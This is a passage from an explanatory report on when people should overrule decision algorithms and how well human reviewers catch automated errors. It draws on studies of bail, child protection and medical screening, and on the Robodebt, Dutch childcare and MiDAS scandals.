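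On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. By overruling the AI, people introduced at least four more errors per hundred reviews than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Here, people corrected 17 more errors per hundred pictures than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

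Human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to perform better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), but this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also the arrangement most laws and company policies are written for.

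Few of those experiments used current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

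The loss is no smaller than in the earlier analysis, even though a language model can explain itself and answer questions. Explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, which the 2024 analysis hadn't found. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. But other features of the experiments could explain these patterns. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excludes papers that haven't passed peer review, so it lags behind the newest models.

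Results varied enormously between experiments, so both analyses are better evidence about average accuracy across experiments than about accuracy in any particular office. Someone judging a hotel review has little to go on besides the review, while a social worker may have a new report from a child's teacher that no algorithm has processed.

### A child-protection experiment that went well

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested an algorithm that social workers could overrule. In one US county, teams of about six met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, which used past records to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The sample was 4,681. Teams looked at the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was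 available.

Hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, among children whose cases went to a team that had the score. The number of investigations didn't rise. If the teams had simply started to follow the algorithm, one would expect them to investigate more of the children with high scores, but they didn't.

Instead, they chose better among children with similar scores. Without the algorithm, children who scored 20 but whom the teams decided not to investigate later suffered far more harm than average, as measured by an index based on hospital records. With it, that gap mostly disappeared, although the teams still declined to investigate about as many of these children. With the algorithm, the teams' notes also mentioned other children in the household, custody, and what was new in the latest report more often, which may explain the improvement. Grimon and Mills think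 the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the current allegation. The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

The law didn't allow the researchers to test whether the algorithm would have done even better alone, so they estimated a best case for it. They ranked children by score, assumed the county would investigate the top 30%, and assumed that no child would suffer because the algorithm skipped an investigation that people had chosen. Even compared with this best case, the teams with the algorithm did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The experiment is strong evidence that the score helped the workers, but weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score.

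The algorithm gave the teams a prediction but no recommendation, so they weren't really overruling it. It predicted removal from home, which is related to what the teams cared about but not the same. A family can be at high risk of removal for reasons an investigation wouldn't fix.

A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in a US court was less encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it covered 1,891 cases, that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and that seeing it made no significant difference to their error rate. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, whereas theirs included about 170 social workers. One judge is too few to conclude that scores don't help in court, but the difference between the trials shows that a score's value depends on how people use it.

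### When experts barely respond to the score

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a score affected decisions at all. A selective US university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant in the 2022 cycle. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. They chose at random which model's score the officers saw, so some applicants got a higher score by luck.

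When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers were largely insensitive to which score they saw. They are probably right that the effect wasn't large. But the margin of error reaches about 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so the data don't rule out that showing the higher score raised an applicant's chances by a quarter.

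The officers did admit more of the applicants with high scores, but this is weak evidence that the scores influenced them. The models had learned to predict the university's past admissions, so high scorers would have tended to be admitted even if nobody had looked at their scores.

The experiment can't show whether the officers were right to give the score so little weight, because selective admissions have no agreed right answer. It does suggest that the officers protected applicants from arbitrary differences between two models, though they would presumably have ignored a useful score just as easily.

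Explicit recommendations can have more influence. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that the recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can point to it, while one who overruled it may be blamed.

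Outside pressure can also make people follow an algorithm more often without using it better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before facing re-election, bail judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed.

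### Broken legs and noise

Meehl, whose review favoured formulas, also gave the best-known argument for overruling them. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, because the injury is decisive and too rare for any formula to have included it.

However, people see too many broken legs. In the earlier example, the algorithm gets 850 of 1,000 cases right. If 20 of those 1,000 cases involve a real broken leg and the algorithm is wrong in 18 of them, a reviewer who overrides only those 20 raises the total to 866. If she also overrides 80 others on a hunch that is no better than chance, she will correct about 11 and spoil 69, and the total drops to 808. She may well remember the 18 broken-leg cases she corrected and conclude that her judgement improved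 the results.

In the bail study, for example, the less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted in the report, such as a threat to a witness. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

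Part of the problem is inconsistency. A formula gives the same answer to the same file every time, but a tired or distracted person may not. In Kleinberg and colleagues' study, a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than the judges did. It had learned their general policy, including their biases, but left out the variation from case to case. If that variation had mostly reflected useful private information, the model should have done worse than the judges.

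Angelova and colleagues compared judges with models of their own decisions. The better judges beat their models, so they were adding useful information beyond the recorded facts. The others did worse than their models because what they added was mostly noise. Any organisation with enough cases and measurable outcomes could try the same comparison on its own staff.

People's attitudes to algorithms also affect which cases they override. In experiments on algorithm aversion, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake relied on it less afterwards, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Other experiments found algorithm appreciation, where laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated output, is a further danger. None of these general attitudes helps people identify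 the particular cases where an override would be useful.

People's reliance on an algorithm can also change over time. An early mistake by the algorithm may put someone off using it for months, or a long run of good advice may make them careless. Few experiments are designed to detect such changes. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance examined how people's behaviour changes with continued use. The average result of a short trial may therefore not hold in an office where staff have used the same score for three years.

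### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied experts such as firefighters, tried to settle when intuition deserves trust in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that the situation must contain regular patterns that someone could learn, and that the person must have had long practice with good feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

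Bail decisions meet the feedback condition poorly. The selective labels problem affects the judge as well as the researchers, because she never learns whether a person she jailed would have caused trouble. She might hear about a released defendant who commits a violent crime, but rarely about the hundreds who turn up to court. This could teach even an attentive judge to be too strict. Hiring managers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, and the child-protection teams often hear nothing more about a family they decided not to investigate.

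The better judges worked under the same conditions as the others, so those conditions alone don't show that nobody in these jobs should overrule an algorithm. Knowing that someone is on medication or has no money for bail may be useful without years of feedback, because the reason it matters is clear. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave greater weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Kahneman and Klein's conditions are most useful for assessing hunches that the expert can't explain.

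### Conditions that favour an override

Overrides are most promising when they rest on a specific fact that the algorithm didn't have, that bears directly on the outcome, and that would change the decision if true. An example is "The score counts an arrest that belongs to someone else," as opposed to a general impression like "I've seen his type before." California's grid operators already must choose from a list of permitted reasons when they override their software. Courts and employers could ask for something similar, but tired officials can learn to pick a reason without thinking, and nobody has shown that such a rule would have improved the bail judges' decisions.

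Some evidence suggests that workers can recognise these cases. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child-protection hotline, where workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score on their screen was a mistaken estimate of the family's risk, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about the family, which could help them notice a wrong score.

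An override is also more likely to help if the person is at least as good as the algorithm at that kind of case, as in the bird experiment. Someone who is much worse overall may still know one decisive fact, but her general impression should count for little. Whether the person or the algorithm is better can vary between cases within a single job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2024 study by Rambachan which estimated that at least 20% of the judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' data made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions only where these mistakes occurred was an improvement, but whether replacing every decision was an improvement depended on how one valued the outcomes.

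The direction of the override matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing an abused child is much worse than an unnecessary visit, a worker can reasonably send an investigator on a suspicion that is probably wrong, but she needs far better grounds to cancel a visit the algorithm recommends. Visits also take time from other families and can harm the people who receive them. Grimon and Mills calculated that requiring the county to investigate every child with the top score would have increased investigations by 20%, for a comparatively modest benefit once workers had the tool.

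People sometimes overrule an algorithm because they have a goal it wasn't designed for. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave lighter sentences to young defendants despite their high risk scores. If the only aim was to prevent reoffending, these overrides were probably mistakes. But a judge who thinks young people deserve more leniency could accept all of the algorithm's predictions and still make the same decisions.

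It is much harder to predict who will override well. Among the bail judges, years of experience, legal training and political affiliation didn't predict who beat the algorithm. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement, and judges who had one were less likely to beat it. Past performance was more informative, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found most of the individual estimates too imprecise to grade a particular judge. A manager who overrules a hiring test twice a month would not do so enough times in her career for her employer to tell whether she should.

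## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's mistakes?

A human reviewer can catch some of a machine's mistakes, but she usually misses more than the organisation relying on her expects. She does best when she has evidence the machine didn't use and the power to stop a decision. In three public scandals, in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, reviewers had too little of either, or the agency had removed the reviewers.

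A reviewer receives a finished answer and has to say whether something is wrong with it, and the answer usually stands if she says nothing. This is a different job from that of the bail judges and social workers, who made the decisions themselves with a score as advice.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, explains why automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder, though engineers often expect the job to get easier. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The routine work kept her in practice, so after months of watching she may no longer be good at it. Yet she takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when she needs the most skill.

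Bainbridge also argued that if an organisation installs a computer because it decides faster or better than people, a human monitor cannot check its answers by working them out again in the time available. The monitor can only judge whether an answer looks reasonable. If she disagrees with it, she has no good way to tell whether she or the computer is wrong.

Attention is also limited. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could watch closely for rare events for only about half an hour. Even in short tasks, people miss things because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

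A good reviewer can also look bad when the machine rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes, and wrongly objects to 5% of the correct decisions, will raise 80 justified objections and 495 unjustified ones, so only about one in seven of her objections is right. If the machine had been wrong 10% of the time, 64% of her objections would have been right. A supervisor who sees mostly false alarms may tell her to object less often, and she will then miss more mistakes.

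The mistakes that get past the software may also be harder for people to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which untrained people checked pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. Reviewers became less effective as the security settings became stricter, because the software had already rejected the faces that were easy to tell apart. At the strictest setting, they caught about 80% of the false matches. Their success also differed between products with similar error rates, so an agency can't infer it from the software's accuracy alone.

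The 80% catch rate for false matches overstates how well reviewers perform, because it leaves out the true matches they wrongly reject. Reviewers in the experiment had a *d′* of about 1, a measure of how well they could tell true matches from false ones, where 0 is guessing. Under the standard model for this measure, reviewers with a *d′* of 1 who catch 80% of false matches also reject about 44% of true ones. A police force might accept that because it can look for other evidence before arresting anyone, but an airport could not turn away 44% of genuine passengers.

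Even a skilled reviewer can have too many cases to check carefully. If it takes 20 minutes to reconstruct a benefit claim from the original records, a reviewer can check 21 claims in a seven-hour day. If her manager gives her 200, she can check about a tenth of them and has to accept the rest unchecked.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine, produces two kinds of error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls acting on a machine's bad advice an error of commission, and overlooking something the machine failed to flag an error of omission. Review arrangements tend to focus on errors of commission. An official who sees only the benefit claims that software has marked as suspicious may clear some innocent people, but she won't find fraud in the claims it didn't mark.

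*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, traced both errors to how people divide their attention. People check a machine less when other tasks compete for their time, particularly if it has been reliable so far. This habit is hard to stop partly because it is often a sensible use of effort. Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

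The effect of wrong advice varies a great deal. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for a patient. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a much smaller effect in an identification task where people answered first and then saw an AI's advice. Members of the public switched to follow wrong advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so 3.9% of the time. However, the cadets showed no comparable advantage in accepting correct advice, so they were not clearly better at telling good advice from bad.

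The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An official who can approve a case with one click, but has to fill in a form to reject it, has the same incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected.

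Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, argued that automation bias is most dangerous when people have to decide quickly. A person with seconds to act can't look for contrary evidence, and so can easily accept a single recommendation on a screen. She therefore advised against highly automated advice in such settings unless the software was very reliable. The evidence on time pressure is less clear in slower work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, notes that earlier healthcare studies disagree about the effect of time pressure and that it may depend on the task.

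### Monitors who missed the largest errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether monitors step in when they are most needed. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted American teenagers' percentile ranks in a national maths test. For each teenager, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The recommendation automatically became the answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it. All participants earned more for accurate answers, but none were told how well they were doing.

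The people monitoring the machine changed 63% of its recommendations, and their changes made the answers slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles when people could adjust the recommendation and 17.4 when they couldn't.

The monitors were also less likely to adjust the recommendations that were most wrong. They adjusted 60% of those that were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the others. When they did adjust a badly wrong recommendation, they changed it by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3). Despite this, people who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in their answers than people who couldn't.

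The most likely explanation is that the monitors had no way to spot the worst errors, because they had only the nine facts the model used. The model's largest errors were about teenagers who did much better or worse than those facts would suggest, and nothing in the profile could reveal this. A teacher who knew the student might have noticed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a reviewer to find the machine's mistakes when she has only its inputs, but weak evidence about reviewers who have other information. The participants were also not experts, and the loss of accuracy was small.

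Sele and Chugunova found that participants were more willing to choose an algorithm's advice over another person's if they could adjust it, and that most thought a human should almost always monitor important algorithmic decisions. A human monitor may therefore make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate.

### Do people lose the skill they need for checking?

Some medical evidence now supports Bainbridge's warning about fading skills, though it is much weaker than press reports suggested. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether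 the software was on.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, but only 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5. The difference remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

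The doctors didn't start using AI at a randomly chosen time, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggested that the doctors might have found fewer growths simply because they were tired or hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this explanation.

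The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt, because the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, one would expect them to do at least as well with the software as they used to do without it. The lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had also changed, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

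Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and 27.2% after the researchers removed it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that unaided detection at a single centre did not decline over three years.

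The Polish and Norwegian results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that relying on AI might have only a temporary effect. If so, the Polish doctors had lost some concentration rather than skill, which would also fit how quickly the change appeared. However, the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

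*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. The three-month period is also short. None of this research covers the case that would worry Bainbridge most, a reviewer who trained after the machine arrived and never learned to do the work without it.

### Robodebt: a bad rule without a check

Three public scandals show different ways human review can fail. A rule may be wrong, so that even an official who applies it carefully does harm. An agency may remove the people who used to check decisions. Or officials may stay in place but approve whatever the system produces. Each scandal involved more than one of these failures, in different proportions.

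Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. Staff had previously examined differences between the income people reported and their tax records, and could ask employers for pay details. From 2016, software compared the records and prompted recipients to explain any difference online. If a recipient didn't respond or couldn't find old payslips, the software spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

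Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, lost her job, and honestly reported no income while she claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while claiming. The tax data and the arithmetic are correct, but her benefits depended on what she earned in each fortnight, which the average can't show.

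Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet didn't disclose the problem. Ministers and senior officials therefore made the most important decision before the software processed any cases. The Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021 and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

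Some human reviewers caught the mistake. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the debts were wrong. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled the same year that an averaged income did not prove a debt. His decisions were not public, and the department continued the scheme without appealing against them. It relied on averaging alone until November 2019. If reviewers can correct individual cases but not the rule behind them, they may have to correct the same mistake thousands of times.

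The rule was the main cause of the harm. Removing the earlier checks spread the harm to far more people, because staff who obtained payslips would have replaced many of the averages with true figures. But requiring an official to approve each debt would have helped little if the official had only the average to look at.

### The Dutch childcare benefits: people in the loop throughout

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaimed it from those it suspected of fraud. Officials took part in this process from beginning to end. A parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), describes how the administration read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove that she had paid 100 euros of her own contribution might have to repay the full amount.

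The administration used several methods to choose whom to check. Its fraud teams targeted all the customers of certain childcare agencies, and a risk model selected individual applications for an official to examine. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later fined the administration 2.75 million euros for processing nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), officials who received a high-risk application were not told why the model had selected it.

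An official then demanded documents, judged them and decided on repayment. In one group of cases, which the National Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials had stopped 232 families' allowances before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. Parents could object, but some waited years for an answer. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, puts the number of parents wrongly told to repay at over 20,000. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

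The model focused suspicion on particular families, but officials and judges imposed the ruinous debts that followed. An official could have correctly confirmed that a receipt was missing and still demanded the full amount. A proportionate rule was needed to address that part of the harm. To help, a reviewer would have needed different powers, such as the discretion to reduce a repayment. The parliamentary committee criticised both lawmakers and judges for leaving parents without that protection.

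### MiDAS: what happened when Michigan removed its investigators

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. According to the plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, and the state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

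A finding of fraud depends on intent. A mismatch between two records may come from a typing error, an employer's mistake or a misunderstanding, and a person's failure to reply through an account they no longer use is almost no evidence of intent. The agency made fraud the default finding, which left the accused person responsible for preventing a mistake they were the least likely to know about.

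The agency stopped making these fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 cases. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives the results:

| | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The difference suggests that human involvement prevented many false accusations. It doesn't show how many, because people may have handled a different mix of cases. The second row shows that even when an official took part, nearly half of the findings were wrong, so about 10,000 people received a false finding of fraud that a human had helped to produce. Bringing officials back into the process would have reduced the harm, but the error rate would still have been higher than any court or employer would accept from a single investigator.

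### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that rules requiring human review can themselves do harm. Green examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, others require officials to keep discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require.

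Green's second argument is about legitimacy. An agency that can say a person reviews every decision may win approval for software the public would otherwise reject. The reviewer's presence then becomes a reason not to ask whether the algorithm is accurate or suitable for the job. The reviewer may also take the blame when the algorithm fails. Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and present evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

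One reply is that these failures discredit poorly designed oversight, not oversight itself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a reviewer needs: power over the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to stay attentive, and intentions that fit the role. Sele and Chugunova's monitors could change the outcome but lacked the relevant facts, while Taylor had the facts but no power to act on them. On this view, their failures are weak evidence about how a reviewer with both would perform. The face-recognition experiment supports this reply, since even untrained people caught most of the false matches when they could look at the faces themselves.

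Green is more persuasive about existing policies than about what is possible. The Dutch officials, and whoever took part in the 22,589 Michigan cases, would have satisfied a law that merely requires a human to be involved. But under Green's own test, an agency could offer as evidence a measurement of how many mistakes its reviewers caught. The remaining disagreement is about whether agencies would measure this honestly and abandon systems that failed. The conduct of Australia's senior officials after the warnings of 2014 and 2017 is a reason to want somebody outside the agency to see the results.

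### Which improvements to review have evidence behind them?

The best-tested remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments in which people judged criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI. In the first experiment, with 150 participants, the AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Participants were less accurate when the advice was wrong, especially if they saw it before forming their own view. Agudo and colleagues also describe earlier experiments, on choosing ingredients and predicting defendants' behaviour, in which people did better if they answered before seeing the advice.

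Most public systems show officials the machine's rating before asking for their judgement. In Catalonia, for example, prison officials see a risk rating from a system called RisCanvi, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They disagree 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. This doesn't prove the officials are careless, because an 18% risk may deserve the label if most prisoners' risk is much lower, and they may be right to agree with most low ratings. But an agreement rate of almost 97% could come from either a good system or inattentive reviewers. Recording each official's own judgement before they see the rating could show which is the case.

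Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer takes as long as deciding it without a machine, so an agency that required this for every case would lose most of the time it hoped to save. The agency could instead require it for the most serious decisions and a random sample of the others. Judging first also doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct answer afterwards, as some of the cadets did. The participants in Agudo's first experiment were members of the public judging three cases online, so the benefit may be smaller or larger among officials who do this daily.

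Explanations do not always help reviewers catch a system's mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations made people rely on AI too much, but helped when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reviewer who reads "This claimant earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight" can't check the figure if she doesn't know where it came from. If the explanation is "This figure is an average, and there are no payslips on file", she knows what to look for.

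Agencies often ask officials to give written reasons only when they disagree with the software. This makes agreement easier, and the data-labelling experiment suggests that even a little extra effort discourages corrections. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove the difference in effort. There is little direct evidence that this improves decisions, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. Officials may simply copy the software's explanation into the form, so it would be more useful to ask which document they checked and what they found in it.

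Airports already test their staff with planted errors. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags, then shows screeners whether they caught them. This gives screeners practice and keeps them from assuming there is never anything to find. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested a related idea in a simulated process plant. People who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment had only 24 participants, so it better supports the general principle of exposing people to failures than any particular way of doing so.

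Planted errors also let agencies estimate how many real mistakes their reviewers miss, a figure they otherwise lack. If a benefits office plants 100 mistaken decisions and its reviewers catch 60, their catch rate is about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. If they also catch 30 real mistakes in the same period, the software probably made about 50, of which they missed about 20. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. A reviewer who notices an absurd date of birth might miss an averaged income. The office would also have to withdraw every planted decision before it affected a real person.

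Reviewers need enough time to open the records in each case, but time alone is not enough. Sele and Chugunova's monitors would probably have gained nothing from another hour with the same nine facts. Managers could measure how long a full check takes, allow that much time per case, and assign enough reviewers for the number of cases that need checking. If that costs too much, reviewers can check a random sample fully instead of glancing at every case. This can reveal a faulty rule, though it won't protect people whose cases aren't sampled.

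Hardly any experimental evidence supports giving reviewers the power to refuse, because it is difficult to reproduce the pressure of an employer's disapproval in a laboratory. The case for it comes from episodes like Taylor's. A reviewer needs to be able to hold up a decision without her manager's permission. Repeated refusals for the same reason should suspend the rule that caused them until someone senior has answered in writing. California's grid operators can already act without permission in an emergency, when they may cut off customers without asking anyone.

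Audits of outcomes can catch mistakes that case-by-case review can't. When Michigan audited its fraud findings, it uncovered about 44,000 false accusations, but only after the state had taken people's money. An auditor could have drawn 200 cases at random in the first month, contacted the claimants and employers, and investigated each case from the beginning. With a true error rate of 85%, about 170 of the 200 findings would have been wrong, and the first ten cases would probably have been enough to stop the system.

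## Which medical decisions can be left to a machine?

Doctors can leave a medical decision to a machine if the decision is narrow and a mistake will probably be caught before it does lasting harm. Screening for diabetic eye disease fits both conditions well, and US regulators have let software do it alone since 2018. In breast screening, software does part of the work, but a radiologist still decides which women to call back. Utah is trying to transfer prescription renewals from doctors to software in stages, and was still in the first stage in October 2026. Health insurers may have gone further than any of these if, as lawsuits allege, they let algorithms refuse care.

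### How much medicine uses AI

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had 1,247 AI-enabled devices on its public list in July 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Companies can sell the listed devices, but the list doesn't show whether anyone uses them. In a federal survey, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI with their patient records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. The American Medical Association found that 66% of doctors used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% in 2023.

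Like the surveys of businesses, these figures don't show who makes the decisions. Most of the listed devices support decisions by measuring or marking something on a scan for a doctor to interpret.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular checks. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another check in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough to analyse, staff need to retake them.

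The device doesn't choose a treatment or look for other diseases, so a patient with glaucoma could still get a negative result.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten clinics. It detected 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. If 240 of 1,000 patients have more than mild retinopathy, a system this accurate will find about 209 of them, miss about 31, and refer about 71 other patients unnecessarily.

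The trial compared the software's results with those of a specialist centre, which graded more detailed images of the same eyes on a scale that earlier research had linked to later loss of sight. This is a much better test than checking the software against the patient's usual doctor, who might also have missed the disease.

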